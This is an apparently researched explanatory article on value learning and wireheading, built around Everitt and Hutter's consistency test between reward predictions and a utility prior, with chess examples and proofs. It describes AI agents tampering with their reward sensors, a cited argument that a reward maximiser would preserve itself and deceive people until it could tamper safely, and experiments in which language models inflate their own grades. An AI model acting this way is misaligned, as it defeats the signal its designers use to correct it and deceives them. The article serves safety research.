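# Matching reward predictions to a prior over utility functions in value learning

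## Learning what to value from a reward signal

Value learning is a way of designing an artificial agent that starts without knowing its goal and learns it from experience. The designer supplies a range of candidate goals and a rule for what counts as evidence for each. Each candidate is a utility function u(s), which assigns a number to every state s of the world. The true utility function, u*, is the candidate that scores states the way the designer or user would. In the simplest version, the evidence is a reward, a number that a person or program sends the agent to indicate how good the current state is.

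An agent of this kind needs two sets of beliefs, one about which reward it will observe in each state and one about which utility function is the true one. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) showed that if the two sets agree wherever the reward arrives undistorted, disagreement between them can rule out actions that tamper with the reward. They left open how to build beliefs that agree in this way.

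The running example is a chess program that receives reward 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This is enough for a moderately capable agent, since winning is the only way it can find to get the 1. But the reward reaches the agent through a sensor, and a more capable agent may find a way to make the sensor report 1 forever, after which it no longer needs to play chess. This is wireheading, which means raising the observed reward by tampering with its channel, without improving the state the reward is meant to measure.

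The term "wireheading" goes back to a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner let rats press a bar that sent current into the reward centre of their own brains. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the rats neglected food and sleep to keep pressing. The same paper mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves in the game. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score.

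### Three designs for the chess agent

In this literature, a reinforcement learner is any agent that chooses its actions to maximise the reward it observes. The standard argument that such an agent will wirehead comes from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagine a "delusion box" between the world and the agent, which runs a program of the agent's choosing on each observation before it reaches the agent. The box initially passes observations through unchanged, and the question is whether the agent would reprogram it.

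Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that the agent assigns probability p to such a box existing, and that it expects an average reward of m if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box gives an expected average reward of at least p, because the box can deliver reward 1 at every step. Leaving it alone gives at most p·m + (1 − p), which assumes perfect reward in worlds without a box. Using the box is therefore better whenever p exceeds 1/(2 − m). A chess agent that averages 0.5 will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure the box exists, if not sooner. For an agent that averages 0.9, the threshold is about 91%.

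Ring and Orseau argue for this but do not claim to have proved it. Their delusion-box argument applies only to agents that plan to get reward. Engineers often use reward to shape a network's behavior during training. A network trained this way need not aim for reward, so the argument does not show that it would tamper with its sensor.

The obvious fix is to make the agent's utility depend on the board. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes an agent that infers a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then computes utility from the model. Everitt and Hutter call this a utility agent. A utility agent for chess gives 1 to winning positions and −1 to losing ones. It gains nothing from a jammed sensor, because the position stays the same. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he can't currently see. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and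 from that belief he judges that they are reasonably happy.

Hibbard supports this with small worked examples and acknowledges that he has no theorem for a broad class of agents. In one example, three on-off variables run through a fixed cycle, with a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step. The agent observes two of the variables, earns utility by matching the third, and can overwrite its own observations at any time. It leaves them alone because overwriting them would make its guesses about the third variable less accurate. Hibbard also notes a gap in the argument, since in a world without chance, an agent that had already learned its model would place no extra value on further observations. Everitt and Hutter give a simpler reason to accept the conclusion, which is that the reward signal does not appear in the quantity a utility agent maximises. Their argument is persuasive as long as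 the utility function depends on the state of the board and not on the sensor's reading.

A utility agent needs someone to write its utility function. This is easy for chess, which Hibbard lists among the cases where the designer can program the whole environment model in advance. It is harder in the physical world, where the agent must learn its model. The designer can only write specifications, such as a description of a particular person and of that person's health, and hope that the agent matches them to the right structures in a model nobody has yet seen. Everitt and colleagues show how this can go wrong even when the agent's beliefs are good. One predictive model might store 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and another might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function written for one encoding would encourage the opposite behaviour under the other.

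Reinforcement learning avoids the difficulty of writing down a utility function, since the designer only has to send a high reward when things go well. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) tried to keep this convenience while giving the agent goals about the world. His value learner holds a probability distribution over utility functions, updates it on evidence, and aims to maximise the correct function, u*. The designer has to specify what counts as evidence about u* but doesn't have to write down u* itself.

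A value learner scores its plans partly by what those plans will lead it to believe about its goal, a feature that causes a good deal of trouble later. The forum essay *Value learners & wireheading* shows why the feature is needed, using a drone that has to deliver a sandwich and does not know whether its customer is at home or at work. The drone gives each possibility a probability of one half, and it can find out which is true at a small loss of utility. Its present utility function is split evenly between the two destinations, so neither looks better and finding out has no benefit by that function. To behave sensibly, the drone has to judge the plan "find out, then deliver" by the utility function it will hold after finding out.

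### The one-step model

Everitt and Hutter put all this into a model with one action and one reward. The agent takes an action a, which leads to a state s. The state includes the position on the board and also the condition of the agent's sensors. A judge looks at the state and gives the inner reward, u*(s), which is 1 for an agent victory, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The agent never sees that number. It sees the observed reward

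r = d_s(u*(s)),

where d_s is the delusion function, a map from inner reward to observed reward that belongs to the state. If the sensor works, d_s is the identity: whatever the judge sends arrives unchanged, and the state is non-delusional. If the agent has jammed its sensor at 1, then d_s returns 1 for every input, and a lost game produces an inner reward of −1 and an observed reward of 1. Ring and Orseau's box could rewrite everything the agent saw. This version rewrites only the reward.

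The model is heavily simplified. States, rewards and utility functions each form a finite or countable set. The judge sees the true state and never errs, so the model cannot separately represent an agent that fools the judge with a doctored scoreboard. Such deception would have to count as another kind of delusion. The agent is also an ideal Bayesian, which means it revises its probabilities exactly as probability theory prescribes. In a later paper, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) defend this idealisation as a consistent theory of learning, but warn against reading too much into Bayesian results when the agent is a neural network.

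### What the agent believes

Everitt and Hutter give an example with three possible rewards (−1, 0 and 1) and two positions, a neutral one and one in which the agent has lost. Both candidate utility functions assign 0 to the neutral position. For a loss, u₁ assigns −1, as in ordinary chess, while u₂ assigns 1, as might happen in a variant where the loser takes the prize. The true utility function is u₁, but the agent does not know this.

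- B(s|a) is the probability that action a leads to state s. The agent in the example has perfect control, so throwing the game leads to the lost position with probability 1.
- B(r|s), the reward predictor, is the probability of observing reward r in state s. If s is the lost position with the sensor jammed at 1, then B(1|s) = 1.
- C(u), the utility prior, is the probability, before any new evidence, that u is the true utility function. Here C(u₁) = 2/3 and C(u₂) = 1/3.
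- C(r|s), the implied reward distribution, is the total prior probability of the utility functions that give state s the value r. For the lost position, C(−1|s) = 2/3 and C(1|s) = 1/3. For the neutral position, C(0|s) = 1, because both candidates give it 0.
- C(u|s,r), the utility posterior, is the probability of u once the agent has observed reward r in state s.

The posterior follows from Bayes' rule:

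C(u|s,r) = C(u) · [u(s) = r] / C(r|s).

The square bracket equals 1 if u gives s the value r and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore rules out every utility function that is inconsistent with the reward and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. A reward of −1 in the lost position rules out u₂ and leaves u₁ with probability 1. A reward of 0 in the neutral position rules out neither function, so their probabilities stay at 2/3 and 1/3.

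Bayes' rule properly applies to the inner reward, because it equals u*(s). The agent cannot see the inner reward, so Everitt and Hutter use the observed reward in this formula instead. While the channel is intact, the two are equal and the substitution makes no difference. When the agent has jammed the sensor, the formula still uses the jammed reading as if it were the judge's actual verdict.

With this notation the three designs come down to three formulas for the value of an action:

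- Reinforcement learner: the sum over s and r of B(s|a) · B(r|s) · r.
- Utility agent: the sum over s of B(s|a) · u(s), for a u that the designer has fixed.
- Value learner: the sum over s, r and u of B(s|a) · B(r|s) · C(u|s,r) · u(s).

The value learner's formula contains both a reward and a utility function u, and the reward enters only as evidence about u. The reinforcement learner's formula has no utility function, and the utility agent's has no reward.

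B(r|s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s, while C(r|s) is the probability it assigns to the state being worth r. In the lost position with the sensor jammed at 1, the agent is certain that it will observe a 1, so B(1|s) = 1. It also thinks there is one chance in three that a loss is worth 1, so C(1|s) = 1/3. The agent can hold both beliefs without error, just as someone who holds a match under a thermometer can confidently predict a high reading without believing that the day is hot. Everitt and Hutter propose requiring B and C to match in every non-delusional state, so that a gap like the one between 1 and 1/3 indicates tampering.

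B(r|s) also differs from the reward models used to train language models, because it is a probability distribution over the readings that might arrive. A reward model learns from human comparisons between pairs of responses to output a score for a given prompt and response. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a typical one, a 72-billion-parameter language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, which its developers use as a proxy for the quality of a response. Under the usual statistical model, the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 5 to every score does not change the predicted preferences. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating the raw score as an absolute utility. In the chess example, a reward model would take the judge's place and issue the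 reward, while B would be the agent's forecast of the judge's number as it comes through the sensor.

### The easy and the hard wireheading problem

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski (2018) splits wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is that agents that act to maximise their predicted reward have a motive to hack the system that provides it. A reinforcement learner predicts what its evaluator will output after a plan has run, so a plan that breaks the evaluator can score very well. The solution is for the agent to have a fixed utility function and apply its current evaluator to the future that the plan would bring about. The current evaluator assigns no value to a future in which the evaluator is broken and the agent has lost the game it was playing.

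Even with a fixed utility function, an agent can fool itself if the function scores its observations. Demski gives the example of a bridge-building system that plays a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. A chess agent could likewise tape a photograph of a won position over its lens. Hibbard avoids this problem by defining utility over a model of the world instead of observations, but the model must be accurate enough to tell a photograph from a board. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard accepts this requirement, arguing that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways first, like a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

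The hard problem arises when the agent has to learn the utility function. The design must then define how much the human likes a plan, and Demski observes that the agent can usually manipulate whatever that definition refers to. Changing the kind of evidence does not obviously help. Everitt and Hutter point out that agents that learn by watching people or asking them for advice have the same incentive to tamper with what they see and hear. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests a quick way to test any such design, by imagining that the agent has a button that rewrites human brains and checking whether pressing it has positive expected utility.

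More data will not remove the difficulty either. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that an agent that receives a large reward may conclude that the sending of the reward itself was what pleased its designers, and that no observation can refute this conclusion. Demski makes a similar point about learning from labelled examples. The hypothesis that "building a bridge" means "whatever the humans labelled as building a bridge" will always fit the labels at least as well as the intended meaning.

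The chess agent is a minimal example of the hard problem. If it deliberately loses and jams its sensor at 1, it observes a reward of 1 in a lost position. Of the two candidate utility functions, only u₂ assigns that position a 1, so the posterior C(u₂|s,1) is 1/3 divided by 1/3, which is 1. The agent initially thought losing was twice as likely to be bad as good. It is now certain that losing is good, even though it has learned nothing about chess or the judge. A value learner scores its plans by the posterior it will hold afterwards, so it rates this plan very highly.

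## Why reward predictions and the utility prior must agree

The value learner assigns the plan of losing on purpose with the sensor jammed at 1 a value of exactly 1, the same as the reward the jammed sensor will show. The two match because, as Everitt and Hutter prove, a value learner with no further constraint gives every action the same value that a reinforcement learner would. Treating reward as evidence about a utility function therefore does not, by itself, remove the motive to wirehead.

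### A value learner without constraints maximises reward

The proof, Lemma 27 in their paper, takes a few lines. Group the terms of the value learner's formula by state and reward:

V(a) = Σ_s Σ_r B(s|a) · B(r|s) · ( Σ_u C(u|s,r) · u(s) ).

The sum in parentheses is the utility the agent will assign to state s once it has observed reward r. The utility functions with nonzero posterior probability all have u(s) = r, and their probabilities sum to 1, so this sum equals r. The full expression then reduces to the sum of B(s|a) · B(r|s) · r, which is the reinforcement learner's formula. When the agent plans, it takes into account that it will believe the state was worth whatever reward it observes.

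In the chess example, staying in the neutral position with a working sensor is worth 0, since both candidate utility functions assign it 0. Losing with a working sensor is worth −1/3, because the agent expects a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. Losing with the sensor jammed at 1 is worth 1, the highest value any plan can have, although it is the worst available result under the true utility function u₁.

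The proof has a small gap because it divides by C(r|s), so it covers only rewards to which the prior gives some probability. Suppose the agent stays in the neutral position and jams its sensor at 1. Neither candidate gives that position a 1, so C(1|s) = 0 and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. Everitt and Hutter assign this plan a value of 0, which is correct if the agent falls back on some mixture of u₁ and u₂. But the observed reward is 1, so the value learner no longer matches the reinforcement learner in that state. A reinforcement learner could jam its sensor in either position and get the same reward. The value learner has to lose the game first, because the prior gives a reward of 1 some probability only in a lost position. Losing on purpose is still its best plan, so the gap does not fix the design.

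The equivalence matters more for capable agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a reward maximiser that understands its own implementation and notices that each past success ended with a high value in a particular memory location. According to the paper, the mere possibility of tampering later would give such an agent reasons to preserve itself and to deceive people until it could tamper safely. If that argument is sound for agents that plan to get reward, Lemma 27 extends it to unconstrained value learners.

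### The agreement condition and the test built on it

What gives the jammed sensor away is the gap between B and C, which is 1 against 1/3 in the lost position. Everitt and Hutter turn this gap into a test. They first assume that no such gap exists when the sensor works:

if d_s is the identity, then B(r|s) = C(r|s) for every reward r.

For the chess agent, the agreement condition requires the probability of observing the reward for a win in some position to equal the probability that the position is a win under the true utility function.

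If B and C agree in every state where the sensor is intact, then a mismatch between them in a state means that the sensor there is not intact. An action a is consistency-preserving if B(r|s) = C(r|s) for every reward r in every state s that a might lead to (B(s|a) > 0). The constrained agent considers only these actions and picks the one with the highest V(a). Everitt and Hutter must also assume that at least one action is consistency-preserving, since otherwise the agent has nothing to choose from.

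They would prefer a stronger rule, under which the agent takes only actions that it believes will leave its sensor intact. But someone would have to read that belief from the agent's internal description of the state, which may be impossible if the agent is a neural network. The consistency test requires only that the designer can query the agent's probabilities. Nobody has to list the forbidden actions or foresee which limb movements might damage a sensor.

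In the chess example, the test works as intended. Losing with the sensor jammed at 1 fails the test. Staying neutral (value 0) and losing without jamming the sensor (value −1/3) both pass, so the agent stays in the neutral position and keeps playing.

### What passing the test guarantees

Everitt and Hutter next show, in Lemma 13, that a consistency-preserving action cannot shift the agent's beliefs about its goal in a direction the agent can predict. In every state the action might lead to, the posterior probability of each candidate u, averaged over the rewards the agent expects, equals its prior probability. To prove it, write out the posterior with Bayes' rule and use the test to replace B(r|s) with C(r|s):

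Σ_r B(r|s) · C(u|s,r)
= Σ_r C(r|s) · C(u) · [u(s) = r] / C(r|s)
= C(u) · Σ_r [u(s) = r]
= C(u).

The last step holds because u gives s exactly one value, so the bracket is 1 for one reward and 0 for all others. Division by zero is no longer a concern, because a reward with C(r|s) = 0 now also has B(r|s) = 0 and drops out of the sum.

By the law of total probability, if an agent weights its possible posteriors by C(r|s), their average equals the prior in every state. The value learner weights them by B(r|s) instead, so the average can differ from the prior. For example, when the agent loses with a jammed sensor, its prior for u₂ is 1/3 but its expected posterior is 1.

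The converse also holds, as long as the agent expects only rewards that have positive probability under the prior. For a candidate u with positive prior probability, only the reward r = u(s) contributes to the sum, so the average posterior can equal the prior only if B(r|s) = C(r|s) for that reward. Within a single state, the test is therefore equivalent to requiring that the agent expect no change, on average, in its beliefs about u.

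The main result, Theorem 14, follows by substitution. In the value learner's formula, collect the terms that involve r and replace their sum with C(u):

V(a) = Σ_s Σ_u B(s|a) · u(s) · ( Σ_r B(r|s) · C(u|s,r) ) = Σ_s Σ_u B(s|a) · C(u) · u(s).

The reward has dropped out of the calculation, so among the actions that pass, the agent behaves like a utility agent whose utility function is the prior-weighted average of the candidates. In the chess example, this average gives 0 to the neutral position and −1/3 to the lost one. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the constrained agent avoids wireheading in the same sense as a utility agent. This again requires the candidates to score the position and not the sensor, as both chess candidates do.

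Lemma 27 still applies to the actions that pass the test, so the constrained agent also maximises its expected reward. It is a reinforcement learner with fewer actions to choose from. Together, Lemma 27 and Theorem 14 show that safety in the one-step model depends entirely on which actions the test removes, since the value-learning formula adds none of its own.

### Conservation of expected ethics

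Lemma 13 is a version of a principle that *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) calls conservation of expected ethics. Armstrong illustrates the need for it with an agent that is evenly split between two goals, baking cakes and causing deaths. It can produce either one cake or three deaths. It can also ask its programmer which goal is correct, and it has already worked out that the answer would be "cake". The agent does not ask, because it would then value only cake and get a utility of 1. If it stays evenly split, it causes three deaths and gets half of 3, or 1.5.

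The agent in this example knows what it would come to believe but does not believe it now. This cannot happen to an ordinary Bayesian's beliefs about facts, because its expected future probability for any hypothesis equals its present one. Armstrong proposes the same rule for values, that no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. In a comment on a later post by Armstrong, Ryan Carey pointed out that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already described roughly the same idea as "Weak Desire Reflection".

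The agent can still learn under this rule, because the rule restricts only the average of the possible posteriors, not the posterior the agent ends up with. Suppose the chess agent loses without tampering. With probability 2/3 it observes −1 and becomes certain of u₁, and with probability 1/3 it observes 1 and becomes certain of u₂. The average probability of u₁ is still 2/3, even though the agent ends up certain in both cases. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk inside, though seeing the milk should. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

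An agent that directly maximised the formula in Theorem 14, without a posterior, would be simpler to build, but Everitt and Hutter explain why it would work badly if it acted more than once. With a fixed prior, it would never learn. If the designer updated the prior after each reward, the agent's utility function would change slightly at each step, and the agent would have a reason to prevent future changes. The constrained value learner judges its plans by the posterior it will hold later, so it has no such reason to resist learning.

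Armstrong found that the simple form of his rule was too weak. Suppose the agent in his example can make three of one product and one of the other, but does not yet know which is the easy one. It will find out before it acts, so it expects a utility of 1.5. Learning that "the moral value is the hard one" would lower its expected utility to 1, so it would avoid anyone who might tell it this. Cake and death are symmetric here, so the expected probability of each goal stays at one half and the rule is still satisfied. Armstrong therefore strengthened the rule to require that the expected probability stay the same conditional on any fact. Everitt and Hutter's version is closer to this stronger rule than to the original, because it must hold separately in every state that the action might lead to.

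Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a chess example of how a rule that holds only on average can fail. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white (heads) or black (tails), and gives it the goal of winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals but not the colours. The probability that its goal will be "white wins" is one half whether it swaps them or not. But after a swap its goal is to lose its own game, which is much easier than winning. Conditional on heads, the swap changes the probability of "white wins" from 1 to 0, so Armstrong's stronger rule forbids it. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether their own test could be relaxed to hold on average over states, and this example is a good reason to be cautious about relaxing it.

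### When the beliefs disagree in intact states

The proofs of Lemma 13 and Theorem 14 rely only on the test, so they would hold even if the agent's reward predictions and utility prior were unrelated. The agreement condition ensures that honest actions pass the test. Without it, the agent may be unable to do anything useful.

Suppose the designer keeps the prior C(u₁) = 2/3, but the reward predictor, based on data from many tournaments, assigns probability 0.9 to a reward of −1 after an honest loss. Honest losing then fails the test even though the sensor works, because 0.9 does not equal 2/3. Ruling out honest losing does the agent little harm, but the same mismatch can occur in positions it should reach. If the predictor assigns probability 0.99 to a reward of 0 in the neutral position, while the prior assigns it 1, staying neutral also fails and the agent has no honest action left. The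 test as stated requires exact equality, so even an error this small can rule out an honest action unless the designer finds a safe way to tolerate it.

Better knowledge in one part of the agent can cause the same failure. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter consider an agent whose planning component has different beliefs from the component that learns the reward function. They warn that perhaps no policy will pass if the planner can perfectly predict what the other component will come to believe. For example, if a chess agent's planner already knew the ordinary rules, its predictor would assign probability 1 to a reward of −1 after an honest loss, but its utility prior would still assign 2/3, so honest losing would fail. One remedy they mention is to compare the expected future belief with the belief the agent would expect to reach under some default policy, instead of with its present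 belief.

Disagreement between the predictor and the prior can also let tampering pass the test. Suppose the predictor has learned from the variant in which the loser takes the prize, so after a loss it assigns probability 2/3 to the judge sending 1 and 1/3 to the judge sending −1. The prior has these probabilities the other way round, so losing with a working sensor fails the test. Now suppose the agent rewires its sensor to reverse the sign of every reward. The predictor then assigns probability 2/3 to observing −1 and 1/3 to observing 1. This matches the prior, so losing with the reversed sensor passes.

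Everitt and Hutter note in the same report that an agent with a single joint probability distribution over the world and the true reward function needs no test, because its expected future belief equals its present one under every policy, by the law of total expectation. They still consider separate components worth studying because engineers find them convenient to build and because full Bayesian reasoning often requires too much computation.

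### Tampering that passes the test

Even when B and C agree in every intact state, some tampering can pass. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge this in their Example 19, which continues the chess example with C(u₁) = 2/3. They state that any action passes if it leaves the agent with a sensor stuck at 0, or with one that turns −1 into 1 and 1 into −1. The claim is correct for the neutral position and wrong for the lost one, as the probabilities show:

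| Position | Sensor | Reward the agent expects to observe (B) | Reward implied by the prior (C) | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Intact | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Neutral | Reversed | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Neutral | Stuck at 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Neutral | Jammed at 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Lost | Intact | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | Yes |
| Lost | Reversed | −1 (1/3) or 1 (2/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | No |
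| Lost | Stuck at 0 | 0 | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | No |
| Lost | Jammed at 1 | 1 | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | No |

In the neutral position, both candidate utility functions assign 0, so the test cannot detect any distortion that leaves 0 unchanged. In the lost position, reversing the sensor swaps two unequal probabilities, and a sensor stuck at 0 shows a reward that has zero probability under the prior.

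Everitt and Hutter use Theorem 14 to give losing with a reversed sensor a value of −1/3, but the theorem covers only actions that pass the test. This action fails when the test is applied properly. The original formula gives it a value of 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · (−1) = 1/3, which is better than the 0 for staying neutral. If the example were right that the action passes, the agent would therefore reverse its sensor and lose on purpose. The mistake in the example doesn't affect the theorem.

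With an even prior, C(u₁) = C(u₂) = 1/2, the reversed sensor passes in the lost position because swapping two equal probabilities changes nothing. More generally, suppose the agent's expectations about what the judge will send match C, and there are finitely many possible rewards. A fixed distortion then passes in a given state only if it shuffles rewards that the agent considers equally likely there. This condition is restrictive and excludes every sensor jammed at a single value, unless the agent was already certain of that value, but the test is still weaker than a ban on tampering.

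Everitt and Hutter tested the constraint in a toy experiment with five positions, ten candidate utility functions, rewards from −3 to 3, and four possible sensors: intact, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. The reinforcement learner always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most parameter settings, only states with an intact sensor met the constrained agent's constraint. States with a reversed sensor usually failed it because the prior was not symmetric. The agents could simply choose their next state, so the experiment checks the algebra more than it shows how a realistic agent would behave.

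Armstrong (2016) raises the same worry about his own principle in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, which lists several things an agent could do if it learned its values by asking people questions. It could ask casually or emphatically. It could build a robot that rewires people at random to answer one way or the other, or a robot that works out what they are about to say and rewires them to say the opposite. All of these conserve expected ethics when the answers are equally likely, and the last is equivalent to the reversed sensor with an even prior.

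The random robot reveals a problem that an uneven prior does not solve. If the chess agent's sensor is replaced with a device that ignores the judge's verdict and, after a loss, shows −1 two-thirds of the time and 1 the rest of the time, B matches C exactly. A test that compares probabilities cannot distinguish a random reading from a genuine one if both have the same distribution. Everitt and Hutter's model excludes such a device only because it treats the delusion function as a fixed map in each state.

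### Does the agent still have a reason to tamper?

Everitt and Hutter reply that an agent that can tamper with its sensor will not do so without a reason. They assume that unless the agent deliberately deludes itself, the resulting state will be non-delusional. By Theorem 14, tampering that passes the test brings no gain. The agent therefore leaves its sensor alone, so the observed reward equals the inner reward and the agent was justified in using the observed reward in Bayes' rule. Everitt and Hutter add that tampering usually takes effort the agent could spend on something else. They also cite the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that altering a signal can never make it more informative, and expect the agent to prefer the better-informed posterior.

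This reply is reasonable for most of the tampering people worry about, but Theorem 14 only makes the agent indifferent to its sensor and gives it no reason to keep the sensor intact. With an even prior, losing with a reversed sensor has the same value as losing with a working one. If an action led to a slightly better position and also reversed the sensor in a way that passed the check, the agent would take it. Any penalty for tampering has to come from outside the theorem.

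Valuing information does not protect against reversal either. A reversed signal contains as much information as the original, and the harm comes from the agent reading it as though it were not reversed. After losing with a reversed sensor, the agent would be certain of u₂ when u₁ was true. It would be as confident as an honest agent, so a preference for decisive evidence gives it no reason to avoid the reversal. The agent also never uses what it learns in the one-step model, so any value of a better posterior must come from later decisions that Theorem 14 does not cover.

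The assumption that sensors fail only through deliberate tampering is also doubtful. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe a house robot that accidentally discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. On the first visit, the robot would predict an ordinary reward, so the action would pass the test and the robot would treat the false reading as genuine evidence about its utility function. The test would rule out the shower once the robot's predictor had learned about the short circuit. Everitt and Hutter concede that someone else may tamper with their agent and that it may delude itself by accident, though they consider such accidents unlikely in most realistic settings.

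Once accidents are possible, an agent with no desire to tamper may still learn the wrong goal. Everitt and colleagues study an agent that uses observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward. They measure its regret, meaning how much less true reward it gets than a policy that knows the environment. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, no policy can guarantee a worst-case regret below half the maximum. Even when the designers have made some states safe and limited the number of corrupt ones, the agent's average regret can reach 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states not known to be safe and rewards run from 0 to 1. For ten such states, this is 0.9. The regret can be this high because a high reading from a good state looks exactly like one from a bad state with a faulty sensor. These are worst-case results for agents without a consistency test,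 so they do not contradict Theorem 14, but they show that a lack of incentive to tamper is not enough to make reward reliable evidence.

Experiments with language models also suggest that removing the incentive to distort a reward signal reduces the distortion but does not always eliminate it. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to do a task and then grade their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, the grades on a summarisation task exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models still graded themselves but the reward came from an outside measure, the excess fell to about 0.55 on summarisation and to zero or below on arithmetic and sentiment classification. Africa and Ting attribute the remaining excess to ordinary overconfidence.

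Agents that learn by trial and error may also fail to do what is optimal even by their own reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also received a bounded reward for relieving simulated needs, and in some runs they had an action that reset those needs. The best policy uses this action once or twice and then completes the task, but the trained agents completed it in only 2 of 80 runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Tampering here brought a small gain, between 0.01 and 0.05 in a simplified version of the task, so the experiment does not test Theorem 14. It does bear on the argument that tampering will be rare because it carries a penalty. In the setting where Metoyer varied the penalty for using the reset action, agents completed the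 task in only 3 of 20 runs when the penalty was 0.01 per use, but in every run when it was 0.1.

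## Extracting a utility prior from reward predictions

The consistency test works only if the reward predictor B and the utility prior C already agree wherever the sensor is intact. In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter sketch a way to arrange this. Any reinforcement learner that plans with a model of the world needs a reward predictor anyway, so they derive from B the prior over utility functions that its predictions imply. If the designer uses that prior as C, B and C agree, at least in the states used to derive it.

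The designer uses only trusted states, those known in advance to be non-delusional, because B also covers tampered sensors, whose readings may not reflect the judge's verdict. Everitt and Hutter do not expect the designer to identify every non-delusional state, but think finding one or a few is much more feasible.

### Setting up the equations

In a trusted state s, the agreement condition gives one equation for each possible reward r:

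B(r|s) = Σ_u C(u) · [u(s) = r].

The designer can get the left side by querying the predictor. On the right, the brackets are known too, because the designer can evaluate each candidate utility function at s. Only the prior probabilities C(u) are unknown, and they enter linearly, so the problem is a system of linear equations:

1. Choose a trusted state, and list the possible rewards and the candidate utility functions.
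2. Ask the predictor for the probability of each reward in that state, and stack the answers in a column b.
3. Build a matrix M with one row for each reward and one column for each candidate. An entry is 1 if the candidate gives the state that reward, and 0 otherwise.
4. For each further trusted state, add its probabilities to the bottom of b and its rows to the bottom of M.
5. Solve b = Mc, where c is the column of unknown prior probabilities.

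For the chess agent, suppose the designer trusts one state, a lost position with a working sensor. The predictor assigns probability 2/3 to a reward of −1 and 1/3 to a reward of 1. The system is then

- reward −1: 2/3 = 1 · C(u₁) + 0 · C(u₂)
- reward 0: 0 = 0 · C(u₁) + 0 · C(u₂)
- reward 1: 1/3 = 0 · C(u₁) + 1 · C(u₂)

and the solution is C(u₁) = 2/3 and C(u₂) = 1/3, the prior that the chess example has used all along.

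When M is square and invertible, the solution is c = M⁻¹b. Usually M has more rows than columns, and Everitt and Hutter then use least squares, which picks the c that makes the sum of squared differences between b and Mc as small as possible:

c = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀb.

This formula requires the columns of M to be independent. If the designer had trusted only the neutral chess position, where both candidates give 0, the two columns would be identical and the only information would be C(u₁) + C(u₂) = 1. Least squares can also return values that aren't valid probabilities when no prior fits the predictions exactly.

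This procedure uses no actual rewards. The vector b holds predictions, so c reflects what the predictor already assumes about the judge. Extraction therefore removes a mismatch between B and C but does not correct any error they share. In the chess example, u₁ is true, but the method assigns it a probability of only 2/3 because that is the predictor's confidence in it. If the predictor had learned from a variant in which the loser takes the prize, the extracted prior would favour u₂, and B and C would agree perfectly but both be wrong.

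Besides a few safe states, the designer needs a finite list of candidate utility functions to fill in M. Each function must be computable from the agent's own description of a state. Writing this list is a good part of the work that value learning was supposed to avoid, although the designer no longer has to know which candidate is right. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much the results depend on the list.

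### How many trusted states are needed

Everitt and Hutter give a lower bound of |U|/|R| on the number of trusted states needed, where |U| is the number of candidate utility functions and |R| is the number of possible rewards, because each state supplies |R| equations and there are |U| unknowns.

The true minimum is a little higher, because the equations from different states overlap. The predicted probabilities in any state sum to 1. Each candidate gives a state exactly one reward, so adding up a state's equations always produces the same statement, that the prior probabilities sum to 1. After the first state, each new one therefore adds at most |R| − 1 independent equations, and k states supply at most k(|R| − 1) + 1. To fix |U| unknowns, the designer needs

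k ≥ (|U| − 1)/(|R| − 1).

For ten candidates and seven rewards, the two bounds are 1.43 and 1.5, which both round up to two states. The difference grows when there are few possible rewards. With a thousand candidates and the three rewards of chess, the original bound is 334 states and the sharper one is 500. A thousand candidates is a small number for anything as complicated as human preferences, yet the designer would already have to certify many more states than "one or a few". Both figures are also best cases, and the designer will need more states unless the candidates disagree with one another in a convenient way.

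### The 2016 experiment

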